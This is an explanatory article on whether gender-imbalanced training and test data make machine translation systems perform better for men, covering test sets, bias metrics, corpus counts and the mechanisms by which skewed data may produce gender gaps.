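# Does gender-imbalanced data make machine translation work better for one gender?

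## What does it mean for a translation system to serve one gender better?

Machine translation is the automatic conversion of text or speech from one language into another. Most systems learn to translate from very large collections of text (corpora), many of which mention men more often than women. In *The GENDER-GAP Pipeline*, Muller, Alastruey and colleagues (2023) warned that unbalanced datasets "may indirectly optimize our systems towards outperforming one gender over the others".

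Imbalance in training data may lower a system's performance for some groups, and imbalance in evaluation data may lead developers to release a system that favours one group. Muller and colleagues at Meta AI cite earlier research for both possibilities but test neither. They counted gendered nouns in existing datasets and did not train a translation system. Testing these effects requires a definition of what it means for a system to work better for one gender, and researchers have used several.

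### Gender in words and gender in people

The English phrase "the doctor" can refer to a woman or a man, but a Spanish translation normally has to specify gender with "el doctor" or "la doctora". *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, a 2021 survey by Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, divides languages into three groups. Genderless languages such as Finnish and Turkish mark gender in little beyond kinship words and forms of address. Notional gender languages such as English also mark it in pronouns like "he" and "she". In grammatical gender languages such as Spanish and Arabic, every noun belongs to a class, and other words, including articles, adjectives and verbs, may have to agree with it. "She is a good friend" therefore has one gendered word in English, none in Turkish ("O iyi bir arkadaş") and several in Spanish. Translation systems have difficulty when the target language requires a gender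 marking that the source word lacks.

Grammatical gender belongs to words, and it need not match the gender of a person. The Italian "il libro" ("the book") is masculine though it doesn't refer to a person, and the German "Mädchen" ("girl") is neuter. Muller and colleagues classify nouns by meaning, so they count "Mädchen" as feminine. They use the resulting counts as a proxy for social gender, meaning the gender a person experiences, which word counts can measure only indirectly.

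### Whose gender, and does the source state it?

A translation can mishandle the gender of a person the sentence mentions, such as a doctor, or the gender of the speaker. "I'm happy" becomes "je suis heureux" in French if a man says it and "je suis heureuse" if a woman does. A translation can also misrepresent the author of a written text, whose gender may show in the style even when no single word marks it. The 2021 survey by Savoldi and colleagues describes research on both speakers and authors. In 2018 Vanmassenhove and colleagues split an English-French test set by the speaker's gender and found that their baseline system translated men's sentences better. In 2020 Hovy and colleagues ran classifiers on machine-translated online reviews to guess each author's age and gender, and found that translation made the writers seem older and more male.

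These distinctions matter for the claim about data because a corpus can be imbalanced in whom it mentions, in who is speaking, or in both. Muller and colleagues counted mentions, so their figures don't measure how many of the sentences came from women.

Only some source sentences specify the gender of the person they describe. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses the example "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation". Here "her" identifies the doctor as a woman, so a Spanish translation with the masculine "el doctor" is wrong. A sentence like this is feminine input. "My husband is a kindergarten teacher" is masculine input because "husband" specifies the person's gender, even though "teacher" does not.

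Ambiguous input gives no such cue, but the target language must still mark a gender. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) gives two French examples, in which "you are beautiful" becomes the feminine "tu es belle" and "you are smart" becomes the masculine "tu es intelligent". Each translation is correct on its own, and the stereotype appears only in the pattern across them. The same thing happens when the source language is genderless. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepL and Google Translate both translated two Finnish sentences with the neutral pronoun "hän" as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

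Ambiguous input has no single right answer, so *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) treats accuracy figures for it as uninterpretable. Researchers can still count how often the output is masculine. *ConGA* (2026), a framework for annotating gender in translation, reports masculine defaults in both systems tested. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) replaced "he" and "she" with "they" in a standard set of English sentences to measure "Prior Bias", their term for the gender a model favours before it takes any cue into account. A strong masculine prior could also worsen translations of feminine input, if the cue in the sentence fails to override it.

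### How developers train and score a system

A conventional neural translation model learns from sentence pairs, each an original and its translation. During training, the model predicts the translation piece by piece, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words of the existing translation more probable. The amount of training data varies widely. *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training* (Choubey, Currey and colleagues, 2021) used 161,000 pairs for English-Italian and 35.7 million for English-French.

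Developers hold out a smaller set of pairs, called the development or validation set, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. For the three languages with the least data, Choubey and colleagues stopped once validation perplexity had not improved for five consecutive passes through the training data. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the held-out translations.

The trained model then produces sentences, a step called decoding. A common method is beam search, which tracks several candidate translations and returns the one with the highest probability under the model. Finally, developers run the system on a test set and score its output, most often with BLEU, which measures the overlap of word sequences between the output and a human reference translation. The English-French baseline of Choubey and colleagues scored 40.5 BLEU on a general test set.

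Gender imbalance can therefore enter through both the sentence pairs used to train the model and the development and test sets that developers use to choose between versions. The second route gives "indirectly" in the original claim a fairly concrete meaning.

The gender balance of the training data is much harder to determine for large language models, which Manna and colleagues describe as the new state of the art in translation. According to the 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues, these models learn mostly from monolingual text, and their ability to translate emerges after further training on instructions. Savoldi and colleagues also report that developers often do not disclose what text they used.

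### Three test sets

A gender gap is a difference in translation quality or accuracy between masculine and feminine input, or between male and female speakers. BLEU scores on general text detect this gap poorly because BLEU treats all errors alike and few words in an ordinary sentence indicate a person's gender. Researchers have therefore built test sets to measure the gap.

Stanovsky and colleagues built WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences in which a pronoun refers to a person identified by occupation. The person is male in 1,826 sentences, female in 1,822 and neutral in 240. The gendered sentences divide evenly between those that fit occupational stereotypes, such as a female nurse, and those that go against them, such as a male receptionist. The set has no reference translations, so a program aligns the output with the English source, finds the word for the occupation and determines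 its gender with a grammatical analyser. Native speakers who checked samples agreed with the program 87% of the time on average, and with each other 90% of the time.

The program makes mistakes. Choubey and colleagues found an Italian translation that rendered a male guard as "la guardia", a grammatically feminine noun used for both men and women, and WinoMT scored it as an error. WinoMT's sentences are also artificial and narrow in range, and Savoldi and colleagues point out in their 2025 review that the structure of some sentences makes them ambiguous. WinoMT is still used, and Manna and colleagues applied it to large language models in 2026.

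*Gender in Danger?* (Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020) uses natural speech. Its test set, MuST-SHE, comes from TED talks by 273 speakers and has 1,062 segments for English-Italian and 1,074 for English-French. Each segment combines audio, a transcript and a translation. In Category 1, the relevant gender is the speaker's own, and only the voice gives a clue to it. In Category 2, the words reveal the gender of the person being discussed, whose gender differs from the speaker's in about half of the cases.

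MuST-SHE pairs each correct reference translation with a second one in which the gender is deliberately wrong. When a woman says "I was born and brought up in Mumbai", the correct Italian is "Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai", and the wrong version has "nato e cresciuto". The two references differ only in gender, so the gap between a system's scores against them reflects how it handles gender. An ordinary BLEU score can fail to show a change in gender handling. When Bentivogli and colleagues gave one English-Italian system a tag stating the speaker's gender, its BLEU score against the correct references hardly moved (24.1 without the tag, 23.8 with it), but the gap between its scores against the correct and wrong references rose from 1.8 to 2.9 points. Only about 2,000 of the roughly 30,000 words in the test set carry gender, so even a large improvement on those words barely changes the overall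 score.

*MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022) uses English sentences from Wikipedia, covers eight target languages and deliberately excludes ambiguous input. Annotators selected passages that mention at least one person of clear gender, nobody of another gender and no first names. They then rewrote each passage for the other gender, so that "she" became "he" and, in one case, "dour nuns" became "dour monks". Each original and its rewrite form a counterfactual pair, differing only in the gender of the person mentioned. Professional translators translated the original from scratch, then edited that translation to fit the rewritten version, which kept unrelated differences in wording out of the references. The main test set has 600 segments, or 300 pairs, per language. In a further 1,100 sentences, the person's gender is clear only from the preceding text.

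### Putting a number on the gap

Gender accuracy is the share of translations that give the person the gender stated in the source, but the test sets apply this definition differently. WinoMT counts an output as wrong if its scoring program cannot detect a gender in it. MT-GenEval counts an output as wrong only if it contains a word that appears in the wrong-gender reference and not in the correct one, so a translation that avoids gendered words passes. On MT-GenEval's counterfactual pairs, a system gets credit only if both halves are right.

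MuST-SHE scores gendered words rather than whole sentences, and accuracy depends on which of those words are counted. One of Bentivogli and colleagues' English-Italian systems produced 41.1% of the annotated words in the correct gender and 17.5% in the wrong one, and did not produce the rest in either gender. *Integrating Language Models into Direct Speech Translation* (2023) uses a later scoring script that reports the share of words produced in either gender as term coverage and computes accuracy only on those words. By that method the same system would score about 70%. Accuracy figures from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same test set.

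The system has to get both halves of a pair right because one that makes every doctor a man will translate half of all doctor sentences correctly without using the pronoun. Manna and colleagues tested Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, on English-Italian translation. Its ordinary accuracy on WinoMT was 48.9%, but it got both halves of a pair right only 13.1% of the time.

We can illustrate the remaining measures with an invented system that translates 100 masculine, 100 feminine and 13 neutral sentences, roughly the proportions in WinoMT.

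| Input | Translated as masculine | Translated as feminine |
|---|---|---|
| 100 masculine | 90 | 10 |
| 100 feminine | 40 | 60 |
| 13 neutral | 13 | 0 |

The system gets 150 of the 200 non-neutral sentences right, an accuracy of 75%. Recall is the share of inputs of one gender that keep that gender in translation. It is 90% for masculine input and 60% for feminine input. Delta R is the difference between the two recall values, here 30 percentage points.

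Delta G, which Stanovsky and colleagues introduced with WinoMT, compares F1 scores instead. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of translations in a given gender that should be in that gender. Without the neutral sentences, the system produces 130 masculine translations, of which 90 are right, so masculine precision is 69% and masculine F1 is 78.3. Feminine precision is much higher, at 60 out of 70, or 86%, and feminine F1 is 70.6. Delta G is then 7.7 points, about a quarter of Delta R. Each time the system translates a woman as a man, it lowers both feminine recall and masculine precision, so both F1 scores fall and the effects partly cancel in the subtraction.

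Neutral sentences distort Delta G further. If the system translates all 13 as masculine, masculine precision falls again and Delta G shrinks to 3.5. With 50 such sentences, Delta G would be −6.3, which would look like a preference for women. Delta R stays at 30 throughout. Choubey and colleagues proposed Delta R because of this flaw in Delta G. They imagined two models with equal accuracy on masculine and feminine input. One translates every neutral sentence as masculine, and the other translates half as masculine and half as feminine. The model that defaults to masculine gets the lower Delta G.

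The problem also occurs in real systems. Choubey and colleagues' English-French baseline (40.5 BLEU) had an F1 score of 70.7 on masculine input and 70.9 on feminine input. Its Delta G was therefore −0.2, which suggests equal treatment. But its Delta R was 13.3, so it preserved the gender of men considerably more often than that of women. A Delta G near zero is weak evidence that a system has no gender gap, at least on a test set that includes neutral sentences.

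Delta S is the F1 score on stereotypical input minus the F1 score on anti-stereotypical input. It can be large even when Delta R is zero. For example, a system that translated every nurse as a woman and every mechanic as a man, whatever the pronoun, would fail equally often for men and women on a balanced test set, but its Delta S would be 100 points. This matters for data balance because a system could learn strong associations between jobs and genders from a corpus that mentions men and women equally often overall.

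These measures cover only whether the gender is right, while the gender quality gap of Currey and colleagues covers the whole sentence. It is the BLEU score on masculine input minus the BLEU score on the same sentences rewritten as feminine, so a positive value means better translations for men. In their German example, a system did a tolerable job of translating a sentence about wanting one's father back. When "mother" replaced "father", the output said that the speaker had taken care of her. The gender was correct both times, so a measure of gender accuracy would have missed the error.

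Most of this work compares only men and women. Of the 133 papers in the 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues, 105 treat gender as binary. MuST-SHE and MT-GenEval cover two genders. WinoMT's neutral sentences use "they" for a person of unstated gender, and Choubey and colleagues note that this does not test how systems translate references to non-binary people. Muller and colleagues put words such as "person" in an "unspecified" class that mixes men, women and non-binary people, so their counts cannot show how often the data mention non-binary people.

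## How unbalanced are the data used to train and test translation systems?

Men outnumber women in most corpora that researchers have examined, but the size of the imbalance depends heavily on what they count. The ratios range from near parity for gendered words in English web text to almost ten masculine forms for every feminine one among German occupation names. Muller and colleagues made the broadest count, covering 55 languages, with their Gender-GAP pipeline.

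### How the Gender-GAP pipeline counts

Muller and colleagues' pipeline starts from a list of about ten common English nouns for each of three classes: masculine ("man", "father"), feminine ("woman", "mother") and unspecified ("person", "parent"). The nouns are general words for people or family relationships, because even languages without grammatical gender have such words. Native speakers of each language translated the list in the singular and plural and added any other forms their grammar requires. Estonian, for example, needs separate forms for "a woman" ("naine") and "to a woman" ("naisele"), so its list is about seven times as long as the average.

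Some translations belong to two classes. Spanish "abuelos" can mean either grandfathers or grandparents, so it counts as both masculine and unspecified.

The pipeline then splits a text into words and checks each one against the list. "My mother was a nurse" adds one to the feminine count because of "mother". "She is a nurse" adds nothing, because the list has no pronouns or occupations. Finally, the pipeline divides the count for each class by the total number of words in the dataset.

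Muller and colleagues applied it to three datasets. FLORES-200 (from Wikipedia) and NTREX-128 (from news) are sets of English sentences with human translations into many languages, and developers use them to test translation systems. The third dataset is a sample of 100,000 documents per language from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages used to train language models and translation systems. The table gives averages across languages.

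| Dataset | Masculine words | Feminine words | Sentences or documents with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES | 0.144% | 0.128% | 10.1% |
| NTREX | 0.224% | 0.180% | 13.4% |
| Common Crawl sample | 0.260% | 0.212% | 12.0% |

Masculine words are about an eighth more common than feminine ones in FLORES and nearly a quarter more common in the other two. These figures come from only about a tenth of the samples, because the rest contain no word on the list.

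### Languages that go against the average

In English FLORES, 0.121% of words are feminine and 0.065% are masculine. Feminine words also outnumber masculine ones in more than half of the 54 languages that Muller and colleagues checked in FLORES. Masculine words are still more common on average because a few languages have very high masculine counts. In Halh Mongolian, for example, 0.874% of words are masculine and 0.274% are feminine. Without Mongolian, the FLORES averages would be nearly equal, at 0.130% masculine and 0.125% feminine. Maltese has the opposite imbalance (0.661% feminine, 0.179% masculine), and leaving out only Maltese would widen the gap between the averages to 0.143% masculine and 0.118% feminine. The average is a poor guide to a typical language because a single language can change it this much.

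The percentages also represent very few words. English FLORES has 23,211 words, so its percentages amount to about 28 feminine words and 15 masculine ones. English NTREX has about 80 feminine words and 98 masculine ones.

Muller and colleagues call a language skewed if the gap exceeds two standard errors (a standard error measures how much a figure is likely to vary by chance). For two small counts, the standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of their sum. That is about 13 words for English in NTREX, so the gap of 18 words is well within two standard errors. The FLORES gap of 13 words is almost exactly at the threshold. Yet Muller and colleagues list English as skewed masculine in NTREX, along with Arabic, where the difference is about one word (55 against 54). Their tables appear to give the gaps as percentages and the standard errors as proportions, which would make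 the errors look a hundred times too small. If so, their count of 30 masculine-leaning languages out of 45 in NTREX is too high.

The Common Crawl sample is large enough to avoid this problem. Its English part has 2.5 million words and is nearly balanced, at 0.120% feminine and 0.115% masculine. The balance also depends on the type of text. Danish is balanced in the news sentences of NTREX but leans feminine in Common Crawl (0.182% against 0.102%), and Lithuanian leans masculine in NTREX but feminine in Common Crawl. Sixteen languages, including Spanish, French and Italian, lean masculine in all three datasets.

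Muller and colleagues warn against comparing percentages across languages, because the word lists are not equivalent and the same sentence has more words in some languages than in others. Some listed words also have unrelated meanings. Vietnamese "ba" means both "father" and "three", so a sentence about something that happened three years ago can add to the masculine count.

### How translation adds masculine forms

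FLORES contains the same sentences in every language, so differences between its English and Spanish versions cannot come from the choice of topics. Both versions have about 28 feminine matches, but the Spanish has about 54 masculine matches and the English has 15.

Part of this increase comes from the word list, which counts "padres" as masculine even when it means "parents". Translators' choices can also contribute. In NTREX, the English headline "Shark injures 13-year-old on lobster dive in California" does not specify the child's gender. The Spanish translation uses "un niño de 13 años" (a 13-year-old boy), and the Catalan translation also makes the child a boy. The translators may have known this from the rest of the article, but a system trained on the sentence pair without the article would still learn from a neutral phrase translated as masculine.

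Choubey and colleagues call this kind of problem label bias. In translation, it means that the translations in the training data mostly give neutral sentences one gender, or get a stated gender wrong. Choubey and colleagues distinguish it from selection bias, in which the source sentences differ from those the system will translate, for example because too few are about women. A corpus can have one without the other. It would still have label bias if its English side mentioned men and women equally often but its German side translated every doctor of unspecified gender as "der Arzt".

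Translations can carry label bias even when the translator has made no mistake. For *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) drew on Europarl, a corpus of European Parliament proceedings long used to train translation systems. For each of four target languages, they chose 750 English sentences that leave people's gender open. The existing translations mostly use masculine forms. "Pensioners", for instance, becomes "i pensionati" in Italian and "die Rentner" in German, following the convention that the masculine covers mixed or unknown groups. Neutral wordings exist, such as the Italian "le persone pensionate" ("pensioned people"), but a system trained on the original translations would have few examples of them to learn from.

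Machine translation can introduce label bias on a much larger scale. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (Bansal, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a training corpus at Microsoft of about 75,000 hours of English speech, which the company's own translation service translated into Spanish and Italian. Women spoke 31.8% of the utterances for which the speaker's gender was known, but most of the translations used masculine forms regardless of who was speaking, so the training data contained few examples of women's speech translated with feminine forms.

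### Counting whole sentences and occupations

Choubey and colleagues counted sentences instead of words, on the English side of five training sets. They classed a sentence as masculine if it had at least one masculine pronoun, no feminine pronoun and none of the feminine words on a list of 104 pairs such as "brother/sister". They used the same rule, with the genders swapped, to class sentences as feminine.

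| Training set | Masculine sentences | Feminine sentences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-German | 4.8% | 0.7% | 6.9 : 1 |
| English-Russian | 2.4% | 0.5% | 4.8 : 1 |
| English-French | 3.1% | 0.9% | 3.4 : 1 |
| English-Hebrew | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 : 1 |
| English-Italian | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 : 1 |

At least 93% of the sentences in each set fall into neither group because they mention both genders or lack the required pronoun. "My mother was a nurse" lacks the pronoun, for example, but the Gender-GAP pipeline would count it as feminine, so the two methods pick out different sentences. Choubey and colleagues measure how often a pronoun identifies a person as a man or a woman in sentences that mention nobody of the other gender. Such sentences are close to what a system needs in order to learn that "she" calls for a feminine noun or adjective in the translation.

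The ratios also don't measure the amount of data. The English-Italian set is among the least skewed, but it has only 161,000 pairs and therefore only about 3,000 feminine sentences (1.9%). The English-French set is more skewed but has roughly 320,000 feminine sentences.

Occupation names in the target language show a much larger imbalance. In *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023) searched OPUS-100, which has about a million sentence pairs per language from sources that include film subtitles, software documentation and the Bible. They started with 40 English occupations, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women according to American labour statistics. Native speakers supplied masculine and feminine translations, such as "Arzt" and "Ärztin" for "doctor".

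In German, they found 1,351 feminine forms and only 7 neutral ones with the inclusive ending "\*in", as in "Mechaniker\*in". The ratio of neutral to feminine to masculine forms was about 1:193:1845, which implies nearly 13,000 masculine forms. The masculine forms outnumber the feminine ones by almost ten to one, even though the list of occupations is balanced. German speakers also use masculine forms such as "Arzt" for a doctor of unknown gender, and the count cannot separate these uses from references to men, so the ratio does not show how many male and female workers the corpus mentions. It does measure how often a system has seen each word it may have to produce. The neutral count is an underestimate, since it covers only one way of writing neutral forms.

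### Who is speaking

Data can also be unbalanced in who produced the sentences. In *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019, first published in 2018) matched the names of speakers in Europarl to information about members of the European Parliament. Women spoke 32% to 33% of the sentences in each of the ten language pairs used in the experiments. (Choubey and colleagues round this to 30%.) In the English-French data, men spoke more than women in every age group except 20 to 30, which accounts for less than 1% of the sentences.

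Speech corpora have a similar balance. MuST-C, a collection of TED talks with transcripts and translations, was the largest freely available multilingual corpus for speech translation in 2020. In *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (2020), Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues labelled the speakers' gender by hand, using the pronouns in their profiles on the TED website. They didn't use software that guesses gender from the pitch of a voice because it is less accurate for some groups and can misclassify transgender speakers. They left out the few speakers who use "they" and some talks by several speakers of different genders.

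The labelled data contain 1,569 talks by men and 725 by women. In the English-Italian part, women account for 32% of the talks, 30% of the hours and 29% of the segments. Microsoft's corpus is far larger and comes from several sources, but women account for almost the same share of its labelled utterances.

Test data for speech are often skewed too. According to *No Pitch Left Behind* (2023), women speak 30% of the segments in MuST-C's larger test set (27 talks) and 45% in a smaller one (12 talks). Gaido and colleagues found that the standard validation set had the same imbalance as the training data, so they built a balanced one from 20 other talks. Five years later, *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) still used the original test and validation sets, combining them into one general test set in which men's samples far outnumber women's.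 By contrast, Bentivogli and colleagues designed MuST-SHE with similar numbers of segments from women and men.

Equal numbers of male and female voices do not guarantee useful examples of both genders. Librispeech, a corpus of English audiobooks, has a balance of male and female speakers, but Gaido and colleagues point out that these speakers are narrators. When a woman reads "I was tired" from a novel, "I" may refer to a male character.

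### Three ratios from one corpus

The measures can give very different results for the same material, as they do for Europarl. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024) took two random samples of 1,000 sentence pairs from Europarl's English-Spanish part. In English, they counted words from a short list that includes "he", "she", "man" and "woman". In Spanish, they used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to find all nouns and pronouns that refer to people and identify their grammatical gender. The table compares their results, from a 2025 revision of the paper, with the count of speakers by Vanmassenhove and colleagues.

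| What is counted in Europarl | Male or masculine to female or feminine |
|---|---|
| Sentences by male and female speakers | about 2 : 1 |
| Gendered words in English | 1.4 : 1 |
| Nouns and pronouns for people in Spanish | 4 : 1 |

The first ratio, of male to female speakers, has little direct effect on the other two. A man who says "I support this proposal" adds to the male share of speakers but uses no gendered word. Vanmassenhove and colleagues also note that Europarl has few sentences in the first person singular, where a speaker's gender would most often affect the translation. Speaker counts matter more for informal speech and for systems that translate directly from a speaker's voice.

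The gap between English and Spanish has two main causes. English often leaves a person's gender open, so "the president" is not counted in English, while "el presidente" is counted as masculine in Spanish. Derner and colleagues also count every masculine plural as male, including "los profesores" for a group of male and female teachers, because they argue that the convention itself makes women less visible. The Spanish ratio therefore combines references to men with masculine forms for people in general, and label bias can raise it even when the English side is balanced.

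Derner and colleagues caution that their English and Spanish methods are not directly comparable. The Spanish method also makes some errors, scoring an F1 of about 90% on 100 hand-labelled sentences. It counts "la persona" ("the person") as feminine whatever the person's gender, though such words make up only about 6% of the data. Errors of this size could not explain a difference between 1.4 and 4.

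The same pattern appears in three other corpora. CCAligned, a corpus of web pages, is almost balanced in English (1.07 to 1) but has more than four masculine words for every feminine one in Spanish. A news corpus has the largest skew, at 3.1 and 3.4 to 1 in its two English samples and 5.2 and 6.0 to 1 in its Spanish ones. The Gender-GAP pipeline counted only 1.2 masculine words for every feminine one in the English news sentences of NTREX. The texts differ, but pronouns are a likely reason for the gap between the two English news results. News stories often refer to politicians or athletes as "he" without calling them fathers or brothers, and the Gender-GAP pipeline would not count those pronouns.

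### Text for large language models

Researchers have published fewer counts for the text used to train large language models, and those counts cover only parts of it. Derner and colleagues also examined official bulletins and parliamentary records in Valencian, which is spoken in eastern Spain. Other developers had collected these texts, which total over 1.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), to train a model called Aitana-6.3B. In samples of 1,000 sentences, masculine nouns and pronouns for people outnumbered feminine ones by 2.0 to 2.9 to 1, a smaller skew than in the Spanish corpora. Derner and colleagues suggest that official documents in Valencian may follow more inclusive conventions.

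The more recent *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) found the opposite imbalance in the data used to fine-tune OLMo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data. The roughly 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses contained 7.7% more female than male nouns and pronouns. But when the researchers used a classifier to label the gender associated with each mention of 15 occupations, most of the occupations came out as predominantly male.

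These results are compatible because a corpus can be balanced overall and still tie particular jobs to one gender. Derner and colleagues give the example of a text with five male doctors and five female nurses. Word totals for OLMo 3's fine-tuning data would therefore be a misleading guide to how a system translates "the doctor".

Neither count establishes how balanced a typical large language model's data are. The Valencian corpora are small and specialised, and the OLMo 3 figures exclude data from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from far more text.

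## How could unbalanced training data make translations of one gender worse?

Researchers often blame skewed training data for the gender gap without explaining how it has that effect. Choubey and colleagues, for instance, write that a model trained on such data "may fail to use relevant gender cues from context", and add that the number of errors can vary with the amount and quality of the data, the subject matter and the languages. Skewed data could cause the gap in several ways. Training puts less weight on errors in feminine sentences, a masculine gender prior can outweigh the cues in a sentence, and a model has fewer examples from which to learn feminine word forms. Each depends on conditions that a particular system may not meet.

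### Errors on the larger group cost more

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct translation a low probability. The algorithm minimises the average loss over all examples. For a corpus of masculine and feminine sentences, that average is

L = p_m L_m + p_f L_f

where p_m and p_f are the shares of masculine and feminine sentences, and L_m and L_f are the average losses on each. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, start their analysis of unequal groups from a general version of this formula. Neutral sentences would add another term but would not change the relative weight of the other two.

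Choubey and colleagues' English-German data have about seven masculine sentences for every feminine one, so p_m is 7/8 and p_f is 1/8. Suppose an adjustment to the model lowers the masculine loss by 0.1 and raises the feminine loss by 0.6. The average loss would fall by 0.0125, so training would favour the adjustment even though it hurts feminine sentences far more than it helps masculine ones. If the data had equal shares of each, the same adjustment would raise the average loss by 0.25.

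The shares matter only if there is a trade-off of this kind. If one version of the model has the lowest possible loss on both groups, it also has the lowest weighted average loss, whatever the weights. A small model may lack the capacity to fit both groups, and will then fit the larger one better. A model with little data may fit its few feminine training sentences without learning a rule that works on new ones. Training may also stop before the loss on feminine sentences has finished falling.

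There is some evidence of this last problem. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues trained systems to translate English speech into Spanish, French and Italian, using the TED talks in MuST-C (*On the Dynamics of Gender Learning in Speech Translation*, 2022). They measured gender accuracy after every pass through the data. The systems had largely learned masculine forms 15% of the way through training, whereas feminine forms improved mostly in the later stages. In the systems that built words from single characters, feminine accuracy was still rising when training ended. Training stopped once the loss on a validation set had not improved for five passes. That set had equal numbers of male and female speakers, so an imbalance in it can't explain the result.

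Longer training would probably not have closed the whole gap. In the English-French systems, accuracy on feminine nouns stayed around 40% throughout training, and it was no better when another word in the sentence revealed the person's gender.

Neglecting the smaller group can also reduce average loss. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) studies patterns that usually predict the right answer but do not determine it, such as a blue background in photographs of boats. It proves that, for a form of linear regression, relying on such a pattern can improve predictions on new data that resemble the training data. In translation, a person's occupation could play the same role. Guessing that a mechanic is a man is usually right if most mechanics in the corpus are men.

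### When the prior outweighs the cue

A model's choice of gender depends on its gender prior and on the cues in the sentence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a simple picture of how the two combine. It multiplies the prior odds that the person is a woman by the strength of the cue, which is how many times more likely the cue would be for a woman than for a man.

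If the prior odds are 7:1 in favour of masculine and a cue favours feminine by 5:1, the combined odds are 7:5 in favour of masculine, so the probability of feminine is 5/12, or 42%. A system that returns its most probable output will choose the masculine form, even though the cue correctly indicated feminine. With a balanced prior, the same cue would make the probability of feminine 5/6, or 83%, and the system would choose the feminine form. For a man, a masculine cue of the same strength combined with the 7:1 prior gives odds of 35:1, or a 97% probability of the correct form.

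The table shows the probability of a feminine translation under different priors. The middle row uses the ratio of masculine to feminine sentences in Choubey and colleagues' English-Italian data.

| Masculine prior | No cue | Feminine cue worth 5:1 | Feminine cue worth 20:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 83% | 95% |
| 2.6:1 | 28% | 66% | 88% |
| 7:1 | 13% | 42% | 74% |

"She" or "her" can be weak evidence that a particular person is a woman, because the model also has to work out whom the pronoun refers to. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her", a model might assign a two-thirds probability to "her" meaning the doctor. If "her" and "him" would be equally likely in a reference to the nurse, then "her" is exactly five times as likely to appear if the doctor is a woman as if the doctor is a man. With a prior of 7:1 in favor of a man, the model would have to assign a probability of more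 than 75% to "her" meaning the doctor before it chose a feminine form.

Neural networks do not do this calculation explicitly, but their errors resemble its results. In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025), Manna, Alishahi and colleagues tested three encoder-decoder models on English-Italian translation, using the WinoMT sentences that go against occupational stereotypes. The weakest model, OPUS-MT, translated 59% of the men in jobs associated with women with the correct gender, but only 9% of the women in jobs associated with men. The strongest, mBART, was correct for 72% of the men and 36% of the women.

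Manna and colleagues found that 82% of the sentence pairs in which OPUS-MT translated both "he" and "she" correctly involved occupations associated with women. This may be because, for a job such as librarian, the association with women partly cancels out the model's general prior towards the masculine, so either pronoun can determine the gender of the translation. For a job such as mechanic, the prior and the association both favour the masculine, and "she" has to outweigh both.

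Words that are irrelevant to a person's gender can also affect which gender a system chooses. In their 2021 survey, Savoldi and colleagues describe an experiment in which changing "the baker" to "the pretty baker" made systems more likely to use feminine translations.

The 2026 study by Manna and colleagues measured the prior more directly. When the sentence contained no "he" or "she", Llama 2 made 85% of the occupations masculine, counting only translations whose gender the scoring program could detect. The researchers also tested two models built by training Llama 2 further. TowerBase was trained on additional text, including translations, and TowerInstruct was also trained to follow translation instructions.

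| Model | Masculine output without a cue | Accuracy on masculine input | Accuracy on feminine input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85% | 81% | 23% |
| TowerBase | 86% | 78% | 23% |
| TowerInstruct | 75% | 73% | 52% |

TowerInstruct's results show a large gain for women and a smaller loss for men, which is roughly what a weaker masculine prior would produce. It also got both halves of a pair right far more often than Llama 2 (37% against 13%), so it must have used the pronouns better too.

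Manna and colleagues compared attention, the weight a model gives to one word while it processes or produces another, in Llama 2 and TowerBase. In one part of the network, the weight on the feminine pronoun rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase, yet TowerBase was no more accurate on feminine input. A model can apparently detect a cue that still has too little influence on its translation, although attention weights are only correlational evidence. The comparison also doesn't show where the masculine prior came from, because Manna and colleagues did not vary the gender balance of any model's training data.

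### A general prior or a separate one for each word?

A model could learn a separate gender prior for each word or a general preference for masculine forms. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) investigated this in speech translation, using sentences such as "I have become a student", in which only the speaker's voice gives a clue to gender. Their models were trained only on MuST-C, so the researchers could count each word's masculine and feminine forms in the training data. On average, the masculine form made up about 70% of the occurrences.

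Of the 197 feminine forms that one Transformer model produced in Spanish, 173 (88%) were less common in the training data than their masculine counterparts, so the model was not simply defaulting to the more frequent form of each word. When Conti and colleagues removed the audio information, the rest of the model, which predicts each word from the preceding ones, strongly favored masculine forms. The audio could override that bias.

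The Transformer gave 77% to 81% of feminine words the correct gender, depending on the language, but models with another design, called Conformers, managed only 39% to 50%. Both kinds learned from the same corpus of talks. Their data was not identical, because the Transformer learned several target languages at once and each Conformer learned only one, but most of the speakers were men in both cases. Models trained on similarly imbalanced data can evidently differ widely in their accuracy for women, depending on how well they use the cue.

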